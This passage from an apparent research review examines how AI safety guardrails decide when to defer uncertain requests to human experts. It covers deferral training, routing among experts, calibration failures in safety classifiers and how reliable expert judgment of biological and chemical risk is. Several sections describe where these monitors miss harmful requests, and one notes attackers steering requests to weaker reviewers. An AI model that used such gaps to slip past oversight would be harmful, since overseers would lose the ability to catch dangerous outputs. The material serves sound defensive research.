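Designers can train the model and the deferral rule together, or keep an existing model fixed and train only the rule. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training them together. They imagine data with two groups, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a model that can only separate categories with a straight line. A model trained alone has to use one line for both groups, and that line may fit neither. A model trained alongside the rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average.

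The advantage of joint training was smaller for a more flexible model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, it added about one point on average, but nearly eight when there were only 2,000 photographs to learn from. The experts in these tests were computer programs that classified some categories perfectly and guessed on the rest.

Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human expert by drawing answers from the labels that people had given the same photographs. This expert was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the model and expert together were 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% with separate training. But the jointly trained system deferred 48% of the photographs to the expert, while the separately trained system deferred 21%. The experiment did not penalize deferral, so more than doubling the expert's work did not count against joint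 training.

Joint training has another drawback for a guardrail. A model that leaves some cases to experts may never learn to judge them, so it would perform worst on those cases if it had to handle them itself because the experts were ill or had too many to review.

Retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive, as Soen and colleagues note, so keeping it fixed is often the only practical choice. Their method compares two reweighted versions of the data, one that favours cases the model handles well and one that favours cases the expert handles well. It defers to the expert when a case looks much more typical of the expert's version. A company whose number of reviewers varies can change the escalation rate by moving a single threshold, without retraining the model. In their experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and more robust when they corrupted the data.

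Either way, the combined system can have worse faults than either the model or the expert alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The model alone flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. When they trained the model separately and let the more confident of the two decide, the gap rose to 45 points. With a different simulated expert, who made more errors on tweets not in African-American English, the gap was 15 points. The error rates of the model and the expert alone are not enough to predict these figures.

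### Choosing among several experts

When several experts are available, the best rule picks the option with the lowest total of expected loss and fee for each case. Suppose a specialist charges $60 a review, misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The generalist from the cost example charges $20 and misses 10% of harmful requests. The generalist is the cheapest choice when the probability of harm is between about 3 and 40 in a million, the specialist is cheapest between about 40 and 390 in a million, and blocking is cheapest above that.

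A company could require two reviewers to approve a request. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. The second reviewer adds little if both have the same training and overlook the same trick. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* develops a way to choose a group of experts for each case and combine their answers, as well as consistent surrogate losses for training a system to pick just one expert.

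The choice of expert can depend on what information the expert sees. Montreuil and colleagues point out that the same information may correct one expert's mistakes but do little for another's. For the virology question, seeing the rest of the conversation might help a reviewer who knows how attackers disguise their aims more than one who knows only viruses. Their rule therefore pairs each expert with the most useful information for that expert, which may be none, before comparing them.

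Training such a system normally requires every expert to answer every training example. This is easy when the experts are other AI models, but human experts such as virologists will not label 50,000 requests. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that asks at most one expert per example, mostly on examples where the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

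Another approach is to predict the expert answers missing from the training data. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a network to predict from a few past decisions whether a given expert would be right on a new image. They used its predictions as artificial labels for training the deferral rule. The tests started with as few as 20 labelled photographs per expert, and as that number grew, the system's accuracy soon approached that of one trained on every expert's real answers. The system could also adapt to experts who were not included in training. However, the ten experts were all simulated, each always right on about 80% of the categories and always wrong on the rest. The researchers chose that skill level because the system would rarely defer to weaker experts, and near-perfect ones would make the model redundant.

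Other systems keep learning while in use, as the available experts change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested one on photographs with three experts, each knowledgeable about four of the ten categories. The system learned to send photographs to the better-suited experts instead of spreading them evenly.

Montreuil warns that attackers may also try to exploit routing by steering their requests to weaker decision-makers or overloading the human experts. For example, if someone learns that questions about fermentation go to a less careful reviewer than questions about viruses, they have a reason to ask about fermentation.

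### Experts who change during the day

All of these methods except the online one assume an expert's skill stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Even in a simple photo-labelling task, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points in the second half of their session.

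Mou and colleagues gave the deferral rule a memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They trained it on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy with the three experts rose from 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% under ordinary learning to defer to 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, because the new version deferred more while the expert was doing well and less once the expert's accuracy dropped. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On tweets, with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points. The method also helped with chest X-rays, for which they exaggerated a published pattern of fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

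Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points on the photographs, though feedback was more useful when the expert performed unexpectedly badly for a while. The system receives that feedback only for cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to an expert, it may never detect that they have recovered.

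For a guardrail, a record of recent correct answers can also be badly misleading. If six of the 1,000 requests in the queue are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 99.4% of the time and look more reliable than a careful colleague who sometimes blocks a harmless request. The record would have to track missed harmful requests separately, and there are very few chances to observe one.

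When a reviewer is tired, the model in these experiments takes over. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight just when the model is wrong, and they want experts to be able to override it. A company worried about an outbreak could instead hold the request until another reviewer is free.

### Deferring with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. It uses labelled cases to make the set large enough to contain the correct answer in a chosen share of new cases, such as 99%. This guarantee holds if the new cases resemble the labelled ones. The sets are usually larger when the model is less confident.

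Bary and colleagues use these sets of possible answers to defer without training a deferral rule. If the set has one answer, the model gives it. If it has several, such as "cat" and "dog", the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. A company can add or remove experts without retraining, as long as it has a record of each expert's past answers.

One test of this used CIFAR-10 photographs and the real answers of 2,571 people. One model alone was right 92.4% of the time, and the most accurate person available for each photograph was right 98.95% of the time. Together, the model and the people reached 99.57% at the best setting. The system asked a person about roughly 5,600 of the 9,000 test photographs, so this accuracy took a lot of human work, though it was spread over many people. The system also needed at least about 15 labelled photographs per category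 for each person. With fewer, its accuracy fell below that of always asking the best person.

This method loses its main advantage on a guardrail with only two answers. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", the reviewer who best tells them apart is the most accurate reviewer overall. Matching cases to specialists would require finer categories, such as biological, chemical and cyber harms. The method would still assume that a reviewer is equally good at every case within a category. Bary and colleagues concede that some trained deferral rules can pick up finer differences, such as the dialect of a tweet.

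The 99% guarantee is also an average over all cases, so when harm is rare, a set that always contained only "harmless" would meet it and miss every attack. Designers can calibrate the harmful cases separately, but a useful 99% guarantee for them requires at least 99 confirmed harmful cases.

Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea to the deferral rule itself. A badly trained rule can ruin the whole system by confidently sending cases to the wrong decision-maker. Their rule can therefore output "model", "expert" or "either". They report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. In an earlier workshop version, they used CIFAR-10 to test two ways of handling the rule's uncertainty, abstaining and predicting by consensus. A guardrail could adapt the second by allowing a doubtful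 request only if both the model and the expert approve it. That would catch more attacks than either alone, but it would also refuse more requests.

### Simulated experts and missing cases

Very few of these experiments involved a person making a decision that a model had handed over.

| Work | Material | Source of the expert's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Partly synthetic decision records | Simulated, some biased or inconsistent |
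| Mozannar and Sontag | Photographs, tweets, chest X-rays | Simulated, in one test from real people's records |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | Photographs, clothing, traffic signs | Simulated |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Photographs | Real people's answers with added errors |
| Mou and colleagues | Photographs, chest X-rays, tweets | Simulated, with one check on real answers |
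| Bary and colleagues | Photographs | Real people's answers |

Only Bary and colleagues used unaltered human answers throughout, and those came from people who had named animals and vehicles in advance, not from people answering cases a model had deferred to them. Madras and colleagues say that real decision data is hard to obtain and evaluate. Mou and colleagues say that their method needs testing with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use. The experiments show that a system can learn an expert's strengths when those strengths follow a pattern and the correct answers are known, but they don't establish that a virologist's mistakes follow a pattern a system could learn.

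For catastrophic harms, finding the correct answers is a greater obstacle than collecting the experts' answers. Bary and colleagues found that earlier learning-to-defer systems trained on between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples, often several thousand. Methods that use few expert answers still require correct answers to check them against. A guardrail especially needs the expert's miss rate, which can be measured only on harmful cases.

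For the virology question, review was cheaper than blocking only if the expert missed fewer than one harmful request in 400. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the expert would have to catch about 1,200 harmful requests in a row to show this with 95% confidence. If the queue receives six harmful requests for every 100,000 requests submitted, a company would have to process 20 million requests, have the expert judge 200,000 of them, and then find out whether each of those was actually harmful. It would have to repeat much of this for every kind of request on which the expert's skill might differ. Specialists could instead write harmful requests for a test, but the miss rate would then describe only attacks they had thought of.

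## Can a model tell which dangerous cases it does not understand?

Experts can correct only the cases they see, and they never saw the two harmful requests that the guardrail allowed in the earlier table of 100,000. A user whom the guardrail wrongly blocks can complain, but a harmful request that it confidently allows looks just like the 98,886 harmless requests it also allowed. If the guardrail learns only from reviewed cases, it never receives the correct label for that request.

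A deferral rule therefore needs a signal that rises when the guardrail is likely to be wrong. Language models provide several such signals, but each misses a different kind of error.

### Signals of uncertainty

The cheapest signal is the class probability. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score *z*, and a safety classifier built on such a model answers with a word like "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute the probability of "unsafe" from the scores of those two words alone:

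$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}.$$

This formula gives an answer for any request, however strange. If every question about fermentation in the training data was harmless, a dangerous one may get a 99.9% probability of being safe, just as a question about bread would.

A designer can also ask the model to rate its confidence, for instance from 1 to 10. This works even when the company selling access to the model doesn't reveal its class probabilities. But ten steps are too coarse to separate a harm probability of 0.3% from one in a million, and the rating comes from the same model that may have misjudged the case. Training on human feedback can inflate the rating further, according to *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing uncertain requests.

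Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical verdicts give 0, and an even split between two verdicts gives 0.69. This method detects unstable answers but misses errors the model repeats every time.

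Different models may not make the same mistake, so disagreement between them is another sign that a prediction may be wrong. Running several large models is expensive, so Rabanser instead compares the predictions of copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Comparing predictions doesn't reveal errors that all the models share. For example, if a dangerous laboratory technique is too new to be in any model's training data, they may all classify it as harmless.

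Measuring how far a request is from the training data could catch that technique, and is one way to do the novelty test described earlier. Software converts each request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and calculates the distance between the new list and the nearest ones from the training data. This method misses dangerous requests in familiar wording, such as the virology question when an attacker asks it.

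Combining signals can help. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was correct, using class probabilities, stated confidence and two labels for inconclusive cases. On about 900 test decisions by GPT-4o mini, never asking a person cost $127 in errors. Escalating on the best single score cost $132, so the reviews cost more than they saved. The combined signal cut the cost to $38 and sent 148 cases to people instead of 331. Gains were less consistent on a harder collection of videos in 12 languages, and for three of the nine models the combination was no cheaper than the best single score. Bachar and colleagues also set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so their savings are weak evidence about errors that cost millions of times as much as a review.

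### How reliable is a safety classifier's confidence?

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* decisions fall in bin *b*. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine safety classifiers on 12 public test sets. The classifiers' average errors were between 14 and 29 percentage points on user requests and between 11 and 28 on AI answers. Several classifiers made most of their decisions with more than 90% confidence. People seeking harm may also shape their requests so that the model is wrongly confident.

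*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers on the same roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the difference between the two raw scores by a constant. The best constant ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which would turn a stated confidence of 99% into about 85% for the least overconfident model and 62% for the most. Scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it did not change the order of the cases by confidence. A company that reviews the thousand least confident cases would therefore review the same thousand as before.

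Hu's results also show how little the calibration error reveals about missed harm.

| Model | Calibration error (points) | Harmful items missed | Errors without review | Errors left after removing the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6 | 9% | 14% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7 | 54% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 8% | 17% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 10% | 26% | 12% |

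OLMo had nearly the lowest overall calibration error of the six models, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 6 points on harmless items and 31 on harmful ones. Even if people had reviewed half of its decisions, a quarter of the rest would still have been wrong.

The class probability separated right from wrong decisions better than stated confidence did for all six models, although stated confidence was better calibrated. Agreement among five repeated answers was weaker than either.

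The dedicated classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the harmful items it missed were outside its scope. Most of these models are small and much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may well miss fewer. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, missed 19% and does not provide its class probabilities.

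Calibration error is even less informative when harm is rare. A classifier that called all 100,000 requests in the earlier table harmless, with complete confidence, would have a calibration error of only 0.02 percentage points. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) suggests that an auditor might tolerate an error of 1 to 3 points, at least fifty times the base rate in that table, because some miscalibration usually remains, especially for rare classes.

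Counting confident errors directly is more useful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts wrong decisions made with over 90% confidence. It finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers it tested, have less reliable confidence than its own model, which is built differently. So a more accurate classifier can still give less warning when it is wrong.

A guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict can produce almost no borderline scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guardrail that wrote out its reasoning scored 99.8% of cases at practically zero or one, so no pair of cutoffs could pick out the borderline ones. A version that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. Bachar and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning raised their models' confidence without improving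 calibration.

A model can confidently judge an ambiguous case to be safe or unsafe. *HumblePRM* (2026) describes three responses from an image-reading model trained with rewards only for its final answers. In one, the model called a warehouse with unlabelled boxes clearly unsafe and refused to discuss financial products. In another, it called an ambiguous gathering of people clearly safe and gave a seven-step procedure for profiling data. The model had described the images largely correctly, so the error came when it turned an unclear scene into a firm verdict. Three examples can't show how common this is, but a deferral rule would not have flagged either of these two cases as borderline.

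### Unfamiliar requests

A guardrail can lose its calibration when only the format changes. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents' actions and on cases with a separately written policy. Every public guardrail they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. One small model had errors of 2 to 9 points on ordinary requests and answers, and 40 to 49 points on the unfamiliar formats.

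They retrained this model on 1,000 cases, each written in several forms, such as a request, a conversation and an agent's log. The training penalised the model when its confidence in one version exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label in the others. It penalised underconfidence less, because a person can still review a case that the model doubts. Calibration error on the unfamiliar formats fell to 6 to 10 points. The retrained model could decide 73% to 78% of those cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% for a version trained without the confidence penalty. Pham and colleagues don't claim that this works for entirely new kinds of danger, where a guardrail against catastrophes would need it most.

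In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was correct. They used 13 safety datasets and tested each predictor on a dataset left out of its training. The three guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs on average. The predictors could still partly rank decisions on the unfamiliar datasets, and the best pairing of guardrail and predictor scored a correct decision above a wrong one about 78% of the time. But the predicted probabilities were unreliable on these datasets, and even the best were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

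The best predictors could accept only 24% to 36% of the guardrails' decisions while keeping the error rate at 10%. These datasets contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does, so a real service would probably escalate a smaller share. Faulkner and colleagues built the system for services that promise customers that no employee will read their inputs. Such services may have no human expert to defer to, so they suggest sending doubtful cases to a stronger model.

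Unfamiliar topics reduce a guardrail's accuracy in some cases but not in others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed whole risk topics from the training data and then tested the guardrail on them. On three of the four topics, the guardrail did about as well as it did with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62%. It is hard for a designer to know in advance which unfamiliar topics will cause such a drop.

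### When asking for more confidence makes things worse

Raising the confidence required for an automatic decision can make the automatic decisions less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that their accuracy never falls as the cutoff rises if, and only if, the decisions in any band of confidence are on average no more accurate than the decisions above that band.

Suppose a guardrail decides 1,000 requests with 90% to 99% confidence and gets 2% wrong. It decides another 1,000 with higher confidence but gets 5% wrong, because a new danger closely resembles harmless chemistry. Raising the confidence cutoff from 90% to 99% sends the first group to reviewers, who catch its 20 errors but spend their time on the group with fewer mistakes. The 50 errors in the second group still go through, and the error rate among automatic decisions rises from 3.5% to 5%.

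Doku expects this problem when the world has changed since training, and much less when the model has few observations. A count of similar past cases is a good guide to reliability when observations are few, but after a change it may describe conditions that no longer exist. On film ratings split by date, abstaining on the cases with the fewest past observations did no better than abstaining at random. With both methods, accuracy fell three times as the cutoff rose. Using disagreement among several models, or information about how recent the data were, reduced the number of drops to one or two. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's unusually large errors also got worse over time. Their score for telling such cases from others fell from 0.71 to about 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

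This is a direct problem for learning to defer, which trains its rule on past errors. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral policy is robust when the data shift. Their two methods estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and use that estimate to choose between deferral policies. Both outperformed earlier systems on fraud detection and improved calibration. A guardrail could similarly use its learned rule for familiar requests and a more cautious one for the rest. But choosing between the two rules depends on an uncertainty estimate, and Doku's results suggest such estimates are only partly reliable after the data shift. Victims also report fraud, so a bank can discover that its rule is out of date, whereas a company guarding against outbreaks may have no confirmed cases to check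 its rule against.

A simpler option is to defer based only on the model's uncertainty, without learning a deferral rule from past cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on a large eye dataset, including inputs unlike those in training, and concluded that uncertainty methods may be a promising choice.

### Can training teach a model to abstain?

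Developers can also reward a model for saying that it doesn't know. One such method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* whether models trained this way make fewer mistakes because they are better at choosing which questions to skip or because they know more answers.

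The study separates these effects by comparing methods that answer the same share *c* of the questions. If the original model got a share *r*<sub>0</sub> of all questions wrong, the error rate among the answered questions is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

*G*<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of skipped questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then skips 30, including 25 of those 40. It now makes 15 errors in 70 answers, or 21%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to 14%, although the model is no better at choosing what to skip.

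Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with the untrained models across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL skipped, the untrained model would have answered 84.29% incorrectly. When semantic entropy was used to skip the same number of questions, without any training, the share was 84.64%. With plain class probabilities, it was only 59.47%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

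Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a separate confidence estimate did slightly better than TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 1.5 points lower. The share of questions answered could also be adjusted after training. Retraining with a different TruthRL reward for abstaining changed that share by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A company that needs to halve its review queue during a staff shortage could do so by changing the confidence cutoff, but probably not with a model trained to abstain.

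Accuracy training also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially for Llama 3.1. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, retrained after each update, largely avoided this problem. But it needs answers labelled right or wrong, which are plentiful for trivia and scarce for outbreaks. Semantic entropy may also transfer poorly to guardrails, because wrong answers to a trivia question can include many different names and dates, whereas a wrong verdict on a harmful request can only be "safe". That might explain why agreement among repeated answers worked so well here but was the weakest signal in Hu's tests.

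A refusal does not show that a model is uncertain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes abstention, in which a model detects a gap in its abilities, from refusal, in which it follows a safety policy. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may have no uncertainty about the request, so sending every such refusal to a chemist would waste the chemist's time.

### Facts, intent and policy

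Many safety classifiers learn from labels that people gave to past cases, so their scores estimate the chance that a person would call a case unsafe. Three requests could each get an intermediate score, such as 20%, for very different reasons.

A laboratory the company has already verified asks for help with a modified vaccine strain, and the guardrail cannot determine whether the modification makes the virus more dangerous. A virologist might resolve this factual uncertainty, but more information about the laboratory would not.

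A user who claims to be a water engineer asks how to switch off an alarm at a treatment plant. The effect of the answer is clear, but the user's intent is uncertain. A water engineer could do little to resolve that uncertainty, but an investigator could check whether the user works at the plant and read their earlier conversations.

Suppose a well-known historian asks for a detailed account of how a cult produced a chemical weapon. The company knows who is asking and what the account would contain. But its rules allow history and forbid instructions, and the account would be both, so only someone with authority over the policy can decide which rule applies.

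Disagreement about policy can be large even when everyone sees the same evidence. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers with different attitudes judged 125 difficult actions by AI agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. The study's guardrail could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost all actions. Knowing more about the actions would not remove the reviewers' disagreement, because they applied different standards.

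Bachar and colleagues built part of this distinction into their moderation system. Besides "yes" and "no", the model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy's definition was inconclusive. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with inconclusive definitions to update the guidelines or retrain the model. Removing these two answers raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. But "inconclusive evidence" still covers uncertainty about both facts and intent, so the vaccine strain and the water alarm would go to the same reviewer.

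When a guardrail is uncertain about facts, it could show the expert which facts are in doubt instead of giving only a score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits scientific claims into conditions and checks whether the evidence supports each one, contradicts it or is missing. A list of the conditions with missing evidence would show the virologist what to look up. Abstaining when confidence was low substantially reduced errors across six language models. However, the paper's confidence score comes from the essential condition with the clearest evidence. A guardrail would need a stricter rule that escalates a case if any essential condition is unresolved.

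*RADE* examines which escalation should follow each kind of uncertainty. The options include human review, requesting missing information, consulting another source and blocking an irreversible action. For the water engineer, proof of employment might be enough. Some requests involve several kinds of uncertainty, and a queue that shows only a score can hide this. A virologist may approve a request because the science is harmless in a student's hands, without knowing that the guardrail was uncertain whether the user was a student.

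## Do human experts judge rare catastrophic harms better than the model?

A reviewer who receives the virology question has to rate how dangerous the answer is, guess whether this user would misuse it, and roughly estimate how likely that misuse would be to cause an outbreak. Some experts can rate dangerous content consistently, but clinicians are poor at predicting what an individual will do, and nobody can yet show who is good at estimating the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe.

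### Rating dangerous content

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far twelve commercial language models would help with chemical and biological harm. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored the results. Three experts in chemical and biological safety then rescored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores or the names of the models tested.

The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

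$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

The term σ²<sub>raters</sub> is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others, and σ²<sub>noise</sub> is everything else. If all raters give each item the same score, the ICC is 1. By a common convention, values of 0.75 or more are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. The three experts had an ICC of 0.91 on the conversations and 0.85 on the answers.

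Compared with the experts, the model judge overrated both how well the models resisted dangerous requests and how dangerous their answers were. Each conversation got a score out of 100 for how well the model resisted a user who pushed for dangerous help over five rounds, and the judge scored these 23.8 points higher than the experts did. Each answer got a score out of 100 for how usable its dangerous content was, and the judge scored these 18.4 points higher.

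Subtracting the average gap would not fix this, because the gap varied. For conversations, it was 17 points when the judge's verdict was "safe", 31 when "borderline" and 40 when "unsafe". The judge understated the danger most in the conversations that the experts considered worst. It did better at ranking, and its order correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for conversations and 0.63 for answers. A guardrail like this could sort cases for review, but a fixed cutoff on its raw scores would be in the wrong place.

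Jin and colleagues also used the expert scores to recalibrate the judge. This lowered the twelve models' average harm scores from a range of 69–78 to 52–56 and left their order nearly unchanged. The result suggests a cheaper use of experts, who could score a sample of cases to correct the guardrail's scale instead of ruling on every case. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is far weaker than the best models of 2026, and a newer one might need less correction.

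Psychiatrists agreed much less in Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three of them rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their ICCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, with 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. They disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD.

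Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good response. The first looked mainly for anything that could hurt the user. The second cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a cold but safe answer might end the conversation. The third wanted responses to fit the user's culture and to say clearly that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. On the scale for such disclaimers, the third psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5. In 96% of the cases where the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2.

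Averaging more raters makes the scores more stable. The ICC for the average of *k* raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}},$$

so a single-rater figure of 0.16 for the likelihood of harm means that it would take about 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may match no psychiatrist's actual judgment. Their raters also hardly separated how bad a harm would be from how likely it was, as the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. The cost calculations for a guardrail need separate numbers for those.

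The studies probably differ partly because the experts were judging different things. Whether a set of instructions is complete and workable is largely a matter of fact, while what counts as a good reply to a suicidal person depends on values and on what the clinician thinks an AI should be doing at all. Jafari and colleagues also chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks.

Another reason is that the ICC depends on how much the items differ from each other. The conversations in *FUSE* ranged from steady refusal to detailed help, whereas the three psychiatrists' average ratings all lay between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5. Suppose reviewers' scores differ from the true level of danger with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true level has a standard deviation of 30 points across the items, the ICC is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.90. Borderline cases are more alike, because the guardrail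 has already removed the obvious ones. If their true danger has a standard deviation of only 8 points, the same reviewers get an ICC of 64/(64 + 100), or 0.39. Experts who agree closely on a test set may therefore agree poorly on the cases a guardrail sends them.

Even perfect agreement among experts wouldn't prove them right. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study with some of the most careful expert grading in this field. More than 500 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model's help. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist operations graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. If two graders' estimates of the probability of success differed by 30 points or more, another expert graded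 the plan. A company could copy these rules for its hardest cases. But nobody can check the estimates by carrying out the attacks, and Gupta and colleagues call the estimates projective rather than empirically grounded.

### Do experts still know more than the model?

Virologists no longer reliably know more virology than AI models. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) gave virologists difficult questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, matched to each person's specialty. With internet access, they answered 22.1% correctly on average. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, reports a similar expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images and places Beam among the highest-performing models.

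The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it measures whether someone can solve a laboratory problem, which is a different skill from deciding whether a stranger should have the solution. The guardrail may also be a small classifier with far less knowledge than the best models. Still, when the guardrail can't resolve a scientific question, a company could try a stronger model before paying a virologist.

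A laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check whether practical experience gives virologists a better sense of what a beginner can do with an answer. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biology tasks related to making a virus, with minimal instructions. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

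| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. Only 17 took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the groups ranked in the same order in over 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how much a beginner has to learn.

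A reviewer with this bias would overrate the danger of many requests, causing more false alarms but not necessarily more misses. The virologists' median forecasts were also less wrong about the effect of AI than about the novices' performance. They rose by 10 percentage points with language models, similar to the superforecasters' 8 points, while the trial found no significant effect. The effect of AI is what matters when deciding whether a guardrail should release an answer, and all the groups overestimated it. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about how much they help a novice now.

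### Predicting what a person will do

If answering the virology question would help an attacker, the reviewer has to judge whether this user is one. The closest large body of evidence on this kind of judgment comes from psychiatry, where clinicians predict whether patients will harm themselves or others and researchers later check those predictions against what happened.

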